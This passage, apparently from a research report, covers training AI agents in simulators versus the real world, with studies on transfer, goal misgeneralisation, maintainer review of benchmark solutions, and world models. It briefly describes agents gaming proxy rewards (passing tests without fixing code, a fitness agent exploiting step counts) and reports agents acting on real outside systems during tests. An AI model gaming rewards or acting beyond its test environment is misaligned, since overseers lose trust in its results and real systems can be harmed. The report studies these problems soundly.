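| γ | Largest possible total | Limit from the simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 333 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 50,000, which is impossible | 8,333 |

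Long tasks are hardest because the limit grows with the square of the horizon. A wrong step can lose the agent all the reward it would have collected afterwards, up to 1/(1 − γ), and there are about 1/(1 − γ) steps at which this can happen. Making the task ten times longer therefore raises the limit a hundredfold, while the possible reward rises only tenfold. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that mistakes about rewards do less damage. Misjudging every reward by 0.001 changes the total by at most a thousandth of the maximum possible total, however long the task.

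The lemma overstates the error for very long tasks because its usual proof adds a new error at every step, so the total misplaced probability can exceed 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much probability the simulator and the world still share. With e = 0.001, the shared probability is at least 95 per cent after 100 steps and at least 61 per cent after 1,000, but it may be less than 1 per cent after 10,000.

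Their worst case has only two states. In the real world, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the simulator, each step carries a one in 2,000 chance of moving the agent to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. In many real tasks, the agent can recover more easily from an error. A robot that misses a cup can look again and reach a second time, losing a few seconds. An agent that misreads a client's instructions on the first day of a month-long project is closer to the worst case, unless somebody notices the mistake.

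The lemma also assumes that no step has an error larger than e. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, Jiang (2020) gave an example in which a single step violates this assumption. An agent has to cross a grid through the only gate in a row of obstacles, and hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. The simulator is right about every square except the gate, which it treats as solid. No route in the simulator reaches the reward, so practising there doesn't help. The agent must still try the obstacles one by one in the real grid, as it would without a simulator.

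Optimistic errors are easier to fix. If the simulator includes the real gate and a few imaginary ones, an agent that heads for an imaginary gate discovers that it is solid, corrects the simulator and plans again. Jiang proved that for simulators of this kind, the number of real attempts needed depends on the number of errors and not on the size of the world. This guarantee requires the agent to alternate between the simulator and the world rather than collect all its real data at once. Whether a simulator's errors hide the good solutions therefore matters more than the share of situations it gets right.

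### Training in many inaccurate simulators

Engineers can rarely measure a robot's friction, weight and motor strength exactly, but domain randomisation lets them train an agent without exact values. At the start of each practice run, the program draws these quantities at random from a plausible range, so the physics differ every time. A policy that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, provided the robot's actual values fall within that range.

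In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. The simulator varied the block's size and weight, the friction, the strength of the motors, gravity, and the colours and lighting in the camera images. The researchers ran the policies on a real hand and counted successful turns until the hand dropped the block or got stuck. A policy trained with all the variations achieved a median of 13 turns over ten trials, compared with a median of zero for one trained in a single fixed simulator.

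In the varied simulator, the hand needed about 100 years of simulated practice to do as well as it did after about three years in the fixed one. The network also had a memory, so it could adjust to the particular block and hand during the first few moves.

A year later the same laboratory trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using a program that varied the simulation more widely as the hand improved. Training took about 13,000 simulated years. The real hand solved the cube in 60 per cent of attempts from a moderate scramble, but only 20 per cent from the hardest ones. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the network had learned only to handle the cube. The lower success rate on hard scrambles fits the simulation lemma, since they need more moves and each move is another chance to drop the cube.

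In a more recent example, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots, including three former world champions, at a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It flew at up to about 96 kilometres an hour using a single forward-facing camera. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, sent commands directly to the motors. The Delft team based the simulation partly on readings from the drone's own sensors, which recorded how it really flew.

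These results are strong evidence that skill can carry over from a simulator to a physical machine. But each system did one task, and engineers could list in advance most of what might differ between the simulator and the machine, such as the friction coefficient, which a program can draw from a range. Such a list is much harder to make for office work, because nobody knows the range of things a client might decide halfway through a project.

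### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game that OpenAI made for studying generalisation. A program generates the levels. In each one, a character runs and jumps past monsters and gaps to reach a coin, which is always at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and their colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran and jumped well, but they often went past the coin to the far right of the level, where there was no longer anything to collect. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward, so training did not favor one over the other.

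This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue something its designers did not intend. It differs from reward hacking, which exploits a faulty score, because CoinRun's score was correct and the agents behaved as intended in training. A more accurate simulator wouldn't have helped, because the levels with a moved coin followed the same physics as the others, so e was zero. An agent tested on those levels in the simulator would have failed there too.

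The fix was a form of domain randomisation. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. However, somebody has to notice the coincidence first. This is easy in a game with one coin, but a language model's training tasks may contain many coincidences that nobody has looked for. For example, if every coding task comes with existing tests, "fix the program" and "make the tests pass" earn the same reward.

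### Would many environments lead to general ability, or only a few?

Researchers have long disagreed about how special an environment must be for training in it to produce general ability. Some think many environments would work if the network is powerful enough. Others think suitable environments are rare, and that most training leaves an agent with narrow skills because those skills already earn nearly all the reward.

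The argument that skill rarely carries over begins with games. The programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft could do nothing else, though each game had once looked like a test of general intelligence. Training rewards an agent for the tasks it is doing and cannot directly reward it for being able to do others. Even where a general agent would score highest, training may never produce one. The usual methods improve a network in small steps, so it can get stuck at a narrow solution that every small change makes worse.

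Human intelligence evolved in surroundings that nobody designed to produce it, but this is weak evidence that suitable environments are common. Only intelligent beings ask this question, and they will always find that their own surroundings were good enough, however unusual those were. A thought experiment that avoids some of this bias is to give every animal species as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or energy use, and wait 100 million years. Suitable environments are common if most species would end up doing mathematics, and rare if nearly all would just become better at hunting or hiding.

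When this debate took shape in about 2020, the best evidence that suitable training environments were not rare was GPT-3, a language model that had learned a wide range of human concepts merely by predicting text. It made some people less sure that environments would be a serious obstacle. Others thought the obstacle was the learning method. They pointed out that a lack of accurate Go programs had never kept researchers from solving Go, and that plenty of games remained unsolved. On this view, a better method might produce a model that reasons well after training on the same text. Those who thought suitable environments were rare answered that the existing games might be the wrong ones, and that what a network learns depends mainly on its data rather than its design.

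Later progress fits parts of both positions. Training on text gave models very broad abilities. But developers then paid for environments to train models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and office tasks, which they would have had little reason to do if text had been enough.

The most ambitious test without human text was DeepMind's XLand, a 2021 collection of simulated three-dimensional worlds with ramps, platforms and coloured objects. A program generates the landscape and sets each player a goal, such as standing near a purple ball or keeping it out of an opponent's sight. Each of the final agents practised for about 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

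DeepMind then tested the agents on games that its researchers had designed by hand and kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward in all but a few, and humans could not score in those either. In unfamiliar situations, the agents often experimented until they reached a state that satisfied the goal. About 30 minutes of extra training improved them on some difficult new games that an agent starting from scratch could not learn in that time.

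This was a large advance on a separate network for every Atari game. Still, the agents had the same body, controls and physics in the tests as in training, and goals of the same form. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that such differences decide how far a skill carries. They separate three things that a developer can have more of, which the maze from the start of this report illustrates:

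| What increases | Example in the maze | What the agent should get better at |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More runs to the same exit | That task |
| Tasks | The exit moves to different corners | Other goals under the same rules |
| Environments | Some mazes have locked doors, slippery floors or a different set of moves | Working out unfamiliar rules |

By these definitions, XLand mostly added tasks. Zhang and colleagues think agents need many different sets of rules, because a fixed strategy then stops working and the agent has to learn how each new environment behaves. Their position paper includes no experiments, but the argument fits the robot hand results, where varying the physics raised the median number of turns from zero to 13.

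### From logic puzzles to mathematics

Language models can also be trained in toy environments, and they start that training with a great deal of knowledge. In early 2025, a project called Logic-RL trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 5,000 puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A program generated the puzzles and checked the answers. Afterwards the model did better on competition mathematics. Its score on problems from the AIME, an American contest, rose by 125 per cent from a low starting point.

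Later that year, the SPIRAL project had a 4-billion-parameter model play Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, against copies of itself. The researchers reported gains of more than 8 per cent on both mathematics and general reasoning tests. They suggested that the model had practised habits in the game that also help on such tests, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

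Both projects tested the models on short problems with one correct answer. The results therefore show that skill learned on puzzles can carry over to exam questions, but not that it can carry over to a job.

### Fictional people and real encyclopaedias

A larger comparison used information search, which is closer to everyday work. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions about a fictional world. A program generated 1,000 people in 100 family trees, assigned them friends, jobs and hobbies, and used a template to write an encyclopaedia article about each person. It then generated about 55,000 questions, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" Each link in such a chain is called a hop, and the longest chains had seven.

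The model was given only the question. It could send queries to a search engine, which returned the three closest articles, and it had to work out the chain over several searches. Its reward depended only on how well its final answer matched the correct one. Since the program had a record of every relationship, it could compute the correct answers exactly. Creating the questions required no human writers or other language model.

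Kabra and colleagues trained four small models (3 to 7 billion parameters) and tested them on questions that also require several searches. Most of the questions were about real people, places and events from Wikipedia. Scores rose by an average of 1.7 times on three older sets of questions and 2.2 times on three newer ones. The models did about as well in a new fictional world of the same size and only slightly worse in one ten times larger, so they had not simply memorised the fictional families.

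The researchers also trained the same models on 55,000 real questions about Wikipedia. These scores are for the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, from one training run of each kind. They measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Test questions | Before training | After fictional questions | After real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
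| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

Training on real questions gave better results on all three older test sets, partly because those sets use the same 2018 version of Wikipedia as the real training questions, some of which came from HotpotQA itself. Training on fictional questions gave clearly better results on FRAMES, which uses Wikipedia articles from 2023, and on the SynthWorlds questions with invented names. On the SynthWorlds questions with real names, training on real questions gave slightly better results, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

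According to the paper's summary, training on fictional data often works better than training on real data for newer questions. Averaged over the three newer question sets, this is true only for the two Qwen models. Real data remained better for the other two, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. One of the two clear wins in the table was also on a test that used fictional facts, as the training did, so FRAMES is better evidence about real searches.

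The two SynthWorlds sets show why fictional training might help. They contain the same chains of relationships, once with real names and once with invented ones, so a model that only searches should do equally well on both, while one that relies on memory will do better on the real names. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap between the two sets was 8 points before training. It grew to 11 after training on real questions and disappeared after training on fictional ones, which the model couldn't answer from memory and so had to practise searching.

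Making the questions more complicated did not always help. In one version, the program added details to the chain, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading". These details were often so distinctive that a model could find the right article immediately by pasting the entire question into the search engine. The model learned to do this and kept doing it on real questions, where it worked badly.

A model trained this way was asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". It searched for the whole question six times in slightly different words and gave the wrong song. A model trained on plain chains first looked for the performer, found Julian Lennon, and then found that McCartney had written "Hey Jude" for him. As in CoinRun, a shortcut had earned the same reward as the intended skill during training.

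### How much did the models learn from human text?

All of these models were pretrained. Before training on the fictional articles, Qwen2.5-7B could already read English, interpret words such as "sister", write a search query and score 44 on HotpotQA. Transfer from an invented family to a real encyclopaedia depends on these abilities, and a network trained only on the templated articles would presumably be unable to read most of Wikipedia.

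Kabra and colleagues found that training barely changed the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3 per cent both before and after. Training did change how the models searched, but the change depended on the model. Both Qwen models learned to search more for longer chains, roughly in proportion to the number of hops. Llama's searches increased and then levelled off, while Phi's showed no such pattern. This variation among four models trained in the same environment suggests that the environment alone did not supply the skill.

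*Spurious Rewards* (2025) gives a stronger reason for caution. It trained a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems but gave rewards at random. The model's score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from abilities that the model already had and began to use more often. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

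Many experiments on transfer from puzzles and games, including Logic-RL and SPIRAL, have used Qwen models, so if a Qwen model scores higher in mathematics after playing poker, the gain could come partly from the same effect. That effect is less likely to explain the search results, because all four models improved and the type of training question affected how they searched. A convincing test would include models from several families and a control group that plays the same games for random rewards.

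The success of small environments for language models is weak evidence that small environments could produce general ability by themselves, because language models are first pretrained on human text. From that text they have already learned about a vast number of situations, as described by people who were in them. A toy environment may then only need to teach a model when to use a skill, which could be why 5,000 puzzles were enough. XLand's agents had to learn everything in XLand, and none of them could do anything useful outside it.

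### Passing the tests and passing review

Better scores on realistic benchmarks do not establish that people can use the work. SWE-bench Verified, as the previous section described, normally accepts any solution that passes its hidden tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers of three widely used programs to review AI solutions to tasks from that benchmark. Maintainers are programmers who look after a public software project and decide what goes into it.

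The maintainers reviewed 296 AI solutions without knowing who or what had written them, along with 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68 per cent of the human solutions, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore adjusted its figures so that the human rate counts as 100 per cent. A model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent.

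After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests. Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which matters because other people have to maintain the code. Others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the original problem.

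The agents were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. But the maintainers also helped them by ignoring the usual requirement to include new tests. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults.

METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected the solutions that failed the automatic tests. This is uncertain because OpenAI's audit, described earlier, found that many tests in the same benchmark reject correct work. METR's maintainers reviewed a sample of failed solutions covering 27 tasks and found an acceptable one for only one task. That supports the assumption, but the sample is small.

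The gap was wider on larger jobs. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 per cent of a small set of real tasks, but none of the solutions the researchers reviewed by hand was ready to use as written. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. METR estimated that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but calls this weak evidence because the estimate depends on which models are included. The essay *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that the data show no improvement in over a year. The data can't settle this because they cover only five models, of different sizes and from two companies. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and developers have since released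 several much stronger ones.

Evidence from whole working days suggests that AI tools are becoming more helpful. METR found that they slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models seem to speed them up. The measured benefit is probably too small, because some developers refused to take part or kept certain work out of the study.

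A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, includes the maintainers' standard in its scoring. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that more than 20 maintainers helped create it and that the best model at its launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 per cent on the hardest group of tasks. Because the score covers only that group, it doesn't show how much AI code maintainers would reject overall.

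### Will better environments speed up progress?

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, rejects the argument that replacing poor training environments might produce a sudden jump in agents' ability. Redwood accepts that better environments will be an important source of progress. But it thinks they had already driven much of the progress between late 2024 and the time of writing in 2025, so their gains were part of the visible trend. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and progress would slow without new ones.

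One objection is that companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. Redwood Research replies that the people and money for environments would have to come from other work that was probably almost as valuable. A second objection is that companies had wasted much of their training through technical mistakes. Redwood estimates that even a fourfold gain in computing efficiency would be worth only about half a year of normal progress, and it expects companies to keep making mistakes as they move to larger systems.

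The post also calculates that a developer spending a twentieth of a $20 billion budget on environments would have $1 billion, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. Redwood guesses that the computing power to train on one hard programming task costs between $10 and $1,000, so spending a similar amount on the task itself would be reasonable. Mechanize's later estimate of $2,400, mentioned in the previous section, would justify spending even more.

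Redwood Research's argument concerns the overall pace of progress, and it can't rule out a surprise. The post suggests that AI has had about one trend-breaking advance every ten years. The argument would also be weaker if environments improved in a new way, for example by rewarding work that maintainers would accept. Redwood acknowledges that better methods of checking answers could help with qualities that automatic tests mostly miss, such as clean, readable code.

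METR's best-known graph tracks the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured in human working time, but these tasks are themselves simplified. *Against the METR graph*, from the news site Transformer, quotes METR's own list of ways in which they differ from real tasks, which includes that all of them can be scored automatically and none involves dealing with other agents. Redwood extended such a trend in 2025 and expected that within about three years agents would complete half of the month-long programming tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. It expected agents to be very useful in ordinary work by then too, but less so than those scores would suggest.

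## Why not train agents in the real world from the start?

Much of the difficulty with transfer comes from training an agent in one place and using it in another. An agent that learned its job by doing it would have no simulator errors to overcome, and would encounter the awkward clients and worn machinery that designers leave out of simulators. Some of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning think advanced agents should get most of their experience this way. The main argument against it is the cost of the agent's attempts before it is any good.

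### Learning from consequences

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that agents like AlphaGo never moved from closed problems, each with one exact reward, to the open-ended world, where rewards are many and vague. Language models can do a much wider range of tasks because they learn from human writing, but Silver and Sutton think this also limits them. A model trained a thousand years ago to match expert answers might have explained physics in terms of gods. People corrected such beliefs by testing them against the world, which a model that only imitates people cannot do.

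One proposal is that an agent should learn from a single long stream of experience, over months or years, with rewards measured in the real world. Suppose a user wants to get fitter. Most of the feedback comes from sensors that track her resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. A neural network combines these measurements into one reward, and the agent learns which advice raises it. If she says after a month that she feels exhausted, the network adjusts and might give less weight to steps.

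Silver and Sutton prefer rewards measured from results because human judgments made in advance limit what an agent can learn. An expert reading a cake recipe may mark down an odd combination of ingredients that would taste wonderful, so the agent never discovers it. If the reward comes from someone who eats the cake, the agent can learn that the combination works.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the program can check proofs exactly, so AlphaProof succeeded on the kind of closed problem they want agents to leave behind. Its success is good evidence that an agent can go beyond human examples where exact checking is possible, but nobody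 can check fitness advice that way.

Measured rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could tell her to clip the tracker to her dog. Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct a bad reward as they notice its effects, though they accept that this guarantees nothing. Correction works best when the harm appears quickly. If a diet damages the heart over twenty years, users could give it good reports for most of that time.

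Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and has hired three of Silver's former colleagues from AlphaStar. Investors evidently take the idea seriously, but their investment doesn't show that the method works outside games and mathematics.

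### A world bigger than any agent

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed defend a more general argument, the big world hypothesis, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). They say the world is always far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best one depends on which part of the world the agent is in. Since that changes, the agent has to keep learning for as long as it works. A simulator cannot replace this learning because it leaves out nearly everything. Sutton's examples include the wear in a robot's motors and other people's thoughts.

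For example, suppose a delivery robot can store only one number, its estimate of how long its route takes. The route takes 40 minutes for half the year and 60 minutes for the snowy half. Any fixed estimate between 40 and 60 will be wrong by an average of 10 minutes. If the robot instead uses yesterday's time as its estimate, it will be wrong on two days a year.

One reply is to give the robot more memory. If it stored one number for each season, it could predict correctly all year without learning anything more. *The World Is Bigger!* tries to meet this objection by describing a setting in which an agent of any size is limited because it is always only one part of the world it has to predict.

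Even if the hypothesis is true, how much an agent must learn after training depends on its task. AlphaFold 2 can predict new proteins without daily updates because the chemistry of proteins doesn't change. A sales agent has to learn what a new customer wants, but putting those facts in the model's prompt may be enough, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Javed thinks some changes are too fundamental to handle through the prompt. For example, people who lose the sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

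Updating the weights during use can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one new example damages what the network had already learned. Javed says that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, avoids this by collecting data from many users and updating its model in large batches. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes letting each weight change at its own speed while continually adding new units with random weights. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, partly to develop this method, which they hope will work well within a couple of years.

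Sonya Huang, their interviewer, objected that several newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build those simulators and correct them each time a car met something new on the road. His point is strongest for the many tasks that nobody would hire a team of engineers to simulate, and gives little reason to avoid simulation where a company can afford the engineers, as with cars.

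### Can robots learn from substitutes?

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes a narrower argument in his essay *Sporks of AGI*. Real robot data are expensive, so researchers often use substitutes, such as simulations, videos of people, or recordings from handheld grippers. Levine thinks these substitutes have a built-in limit that becomes more serious as the networks improve.

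A skill learned in a substitute environment carries over to the real world only where the network responds to both in the same way. A more powerful network picks up finer differences, such as the slightly wrong way a simulated towel folds. It can then learn one behaviour for simulated towels and another for real ones, so less of its training carries over. Designers can hide the differences, for example by removing detail from the images, but this also removes detail that would help the robot with real towels.

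The weakest step in this argument is to assume that an agent able to tell a simulation from the real world will learn nothing useful from the simulation. Pilots know that a flight simulator isn't an aeroplane, and they still learn from it. The podcaster Patel put this example to Levine in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). Levine replied that a pilot treats the simulator as preparation for carrying passengers, whereas a network gets two tasks to master and no sign that one is preparation for the other.

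But Levine also told Patel that large models get better at using simulation and other substitutes once they have learned from plenty of real data, as language models have with synthetic text. He would therefore start with real data and supplement it with substitutes, which is milder advice than the argument about shrinking overlap suggests. His company builds robots that learn from real data, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, though it also fits what happened with language models.

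This leaves open how much real data is enough. One reader of Levine's essay pointed out that tennis players can develop most of their skill in drills before playing real opponents. Another suggested that enough domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training, might overcome the limit. The robot hand and the racing drone in the previous section both learned their skills in simulation, which supports these readers, but towels and kitchens are harder to simulate than a rigid block or a drone.

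Levine also argues that experience an agent makes up cannot teach it anything new about the world. This is true of facts, because practice in a simulator cannot reveal that the simulator models friction incorrectly. But AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the strongest Go programs by playing against itself, without learning any new rules. Practice can turn information an agent already has into skill. Simulation is most limited when the missing information is about the world.

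### What a million attempts would cost

Suppose a robot needs a million attempts to learn to put dishes in a rack. Each attempt takes 30 seconds, and a person then needs 30 seconds to put the dishes back. The laboratory has 20 robot arms at $3,000 each, the price Levine gave for the arms his company uses. The research robot he worked with in 2014 cost $400,000. The laboratory could instead use a simulator that runs 1,000 copies at once, each ten times faster than real time. The other figures in the table are also assumptions.

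| | 20 real arms | 1,000 simulated arms |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt, including the reset | 1 minute | 3 seconds |
| Time for a million attempts | 35 days, day and night | 50 minutes |
| Robots | $60,000 | None |
| Labour for resets, at $20 an hour | $167,000 | None |
| Breakages, at $500 for every 10,000 attempts | $50,000 | None |

A well-funded company could pay the $277,000 for the real arms. The delay is harder to accept, because researchers rarely get a design right the first time. Trying ten designs one after another would take nearly a year on the real arms and about eight hours in the simulator. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the simulator and renting computers to run it. The simulator's dishes also may not slide or break as real ones do.

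Some skills need far more practice than this. Twenty real robot hands would need 650 years to match the simulated practice behind OpenAI's Rubik's cube results.

Real-world training takes far less time if the robot already knows a good deal. If only 1,000 attempts remained, the 20 real arms would finish them in 50 minutes, the same time the simulator takes to make a million. This is why Levine wants robots to learn first from human demonstrations and then from their own attempts. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that training on its robots' own experience, together with corrections from people, more than doubled the rate at which they completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. But in his 2026 talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine said that most robot learning still relied primarily on demonstrations.

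Real-world testing adds to the cost. Developers have to test a general-purpose robot on every chore, in many different homes, each time its software changes, while a robot that does one chore needs only one set of trials. The more general the robot, the more its developers need a cheap simulated test, even if they train it entirely in the real world.

### Late rewards and permanent mistakes

Some attempts take much longer than a minute. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that develops machine-learning systems, where a single action, such as training a model, can take days. If each attempt took one day and a company could run 100 at a time, a million attempts would take about 27 years.

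Late results are also harder to learn from. While one agent waits for its result, others finish, and training keeps changing the network they share. By the time the slow result arrives, the network may behave quite differently from the version that chose the action. Training methods correct for this with a ratio:

probability of the action now / probability of the action when the agent chose it

If each update makes a rare action 2 per cent more likely, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is about 7 after 100 updates. The method would then count that action's result about seven times. If it did this for every old result, a few lucky or unlucky ones could dominate the training. Common methods therefore stop strengthening an action once the ratio passes a limit, often 1.2. The action in this example passes that limit after ten updates, and if its good result arrives later than that,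 the agent learns nothing from it.

Rewards in the real world are noisy as well. Suppose an agent writes to customers, and a better letter would raise the share who renew their contracts from 50 to 52 per cent. The company would need to send each letter to about 10,000 customers to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and might wait a year for the result. In a simulator, researchers can start from the same situation twice and change only the letter.

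Some mistakes also can't be undone. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, describes a proposal to let an agent control magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. The agent could learn which settings work by trying them, but a bad setting would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver, who was on the same panel, recommended reinforcement learning for areas where "mistakes are small" and an agent can learn from them before it makes a large one. His advice excludes some of the work people would most like a reliable agent to do.

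Training agents on real software can also cause harm. An agent practising on a live account could send money or delete files, so Yang recommends training it on a realistic copy of the computer and the internet. In 2026 several developers reported that agents had acted on real outside systems during tests, so developers can't assume that a test environment is isolated.

Silver and Sutton see one advantage in slow trials, because the need for physical experience may limit how fast AI can improve itself. A new drug, for example, has to go through trials with patients however clever its designer is. The limit would be weaker for abilities that an agent can practise entirely on computers, such as programming.

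### Practising inside a learned model

A world model is a simulator that a network learns from data. Yang proposes that agents should do most of their practice in one and use the real world mainly to collect data and check results. For a robot, the process works like this:

1. Real robots record what their cameras saw, what they did, what happened next and whether the attempt succeeded.
2. One network learns to predict the next images from the current ones and the robot's action. Another judges from the images whether the task has succeeded.
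3. The agent starts from a recorded scene and chooses an action. The first network predicts the result, the agent chooses again from there, and so on until the attempt ends. Training then strengthens the actions that led to predicted success.
4. The improved agent makes a small number of real attempts, and developers use the results to correct both the agent and the world model.

Sutton published an early version of this cycle, called Dyna, in 1991. He and Javed still favour it, because an agent can correct a model it learned itself without waiting for an engineer to find the fault. Javed told Sequoia Capital that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves". Their argument for real experience is therefore compatible with a lot of simulated practice.

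A learned model still makes mistakes, which can add up over a long task, as the simulation lemma describes. An agent trained in the model also tends to learn to exploit the mistakes that favour it. Suppose a robot can grip a cup in 100 ways, each of which really works half the time, and the data contain four trials of each. There is a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one grip worked all four times. A model that simply matched the recorded success rates would predict that this grip never fails, and an agent practising in the model would learn to use it. The agent would succeed every time in the model but drop about half the real cups.

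Real trials can correct this error. If the robot tries its preferred grip another 20 times and succeeds 10 times, the recorded success rate falls from 100 to 58 per cent, and the agent starts trying other grips. The opposite error lasts longer. If someone tried an excellent grip once and it happened to fail, the model predicts that the grip is useless, so the agent never tries it again, much as Jiang's agent never found the gate that its simulator treated as solid. Developers can reduce this problem by having the robot sometimes try actions on which the model has little data.

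The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) warns that a confidently wrong model can be worse than none. It also distinguishes consulting a model before a decision from training on the model's predictions. A wrong prediction may spoil the one decision it informs, but in training it can change how the agent behaves from then on.

A result from October 2025 suggests that the method can work on real robots. Researchers at Stanford and Tsinghua University trained a world model called Ctrl-World on about 95,000 recordings of robot arms in 564 scenes. They then ran an existing robot policy in the model and trained it further on its successful simulated attempts. Its average success rate on real tasks rose from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent.

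That is a large improvement without practising the tasks on a real arm, but it depended on many real recordings that other laboratories had already made. The model could also keep a scene consistent for only a little over 20 seconds, which is long enough to pick up and move an object but not to clean a kitchen.

### Using laboratory experiments as feedback

Kyle Cranmer, a physicist on the panel that Harris covered, said that reinforcement learning works well where experiments are fast and almost free, and that physical experiments are neither. Automated laboratories reduce this problem by running many experiments at once.

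In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using real experiments in this way to search for a cheaper recipe for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's automated laboratory made and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the protein cost $422 a gram to produce, 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698.

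Each round ran about 6,000 reactions on average, so the model had to wait for results only six times. A bad recipe wasted one tiny sample, and every sample produced a number that could be compared with the others. Few open-ended jobs have these advantages. For example, a company can't have 6,000 agents each handle the same client separately and then keep only the best result.

The experiment was also a search for a better recipe, so it provides evidence of useful output but very little evidence of transferable skill. OpenAI and Ginkgo both had a commercial interest in a good result. They tested only one protein, and people still had to handle the reagents and improve the laboratory procedure. The feedback came from real chemistry, but the task was narrow, with a list of ingredients as the input and cost per gram as the score.

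## Can agents set their own practice problems?

GPT-5 planned its own experiments in Ginkgo's laboratory, but people chose the protein, the ingredients and the score. People made similar choices for almost every system described so far, and they have to make new ones whenever the training tasks become too easy for a model. Some researchers have therefore tried to have the model produce its own curriculum, the sequence of problems it trains on. A model can write exercises from scratch or create variants of a problem it can't yet solve. An agent can also pick out subproblems while it works on a larger task.

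### Obstacle courses that change with the learner

In 2019 Jeff Clune, then at Uber, proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would automate the whole search for the components of intelligence. One part would search for network designs, another for learning rules, and a third would generate the environments to train in. Clune argued that most researchers instead look for the components one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. He pointed to evolution as a precedent for his approach because it produced human intelligence without a designer, but evolution used far more trials than any laboratory could run.

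POET, which Clune and his colleagues published the same year, generated environments for a simulated two-legged walker. It started from nearly flat ground and repeated four steps:

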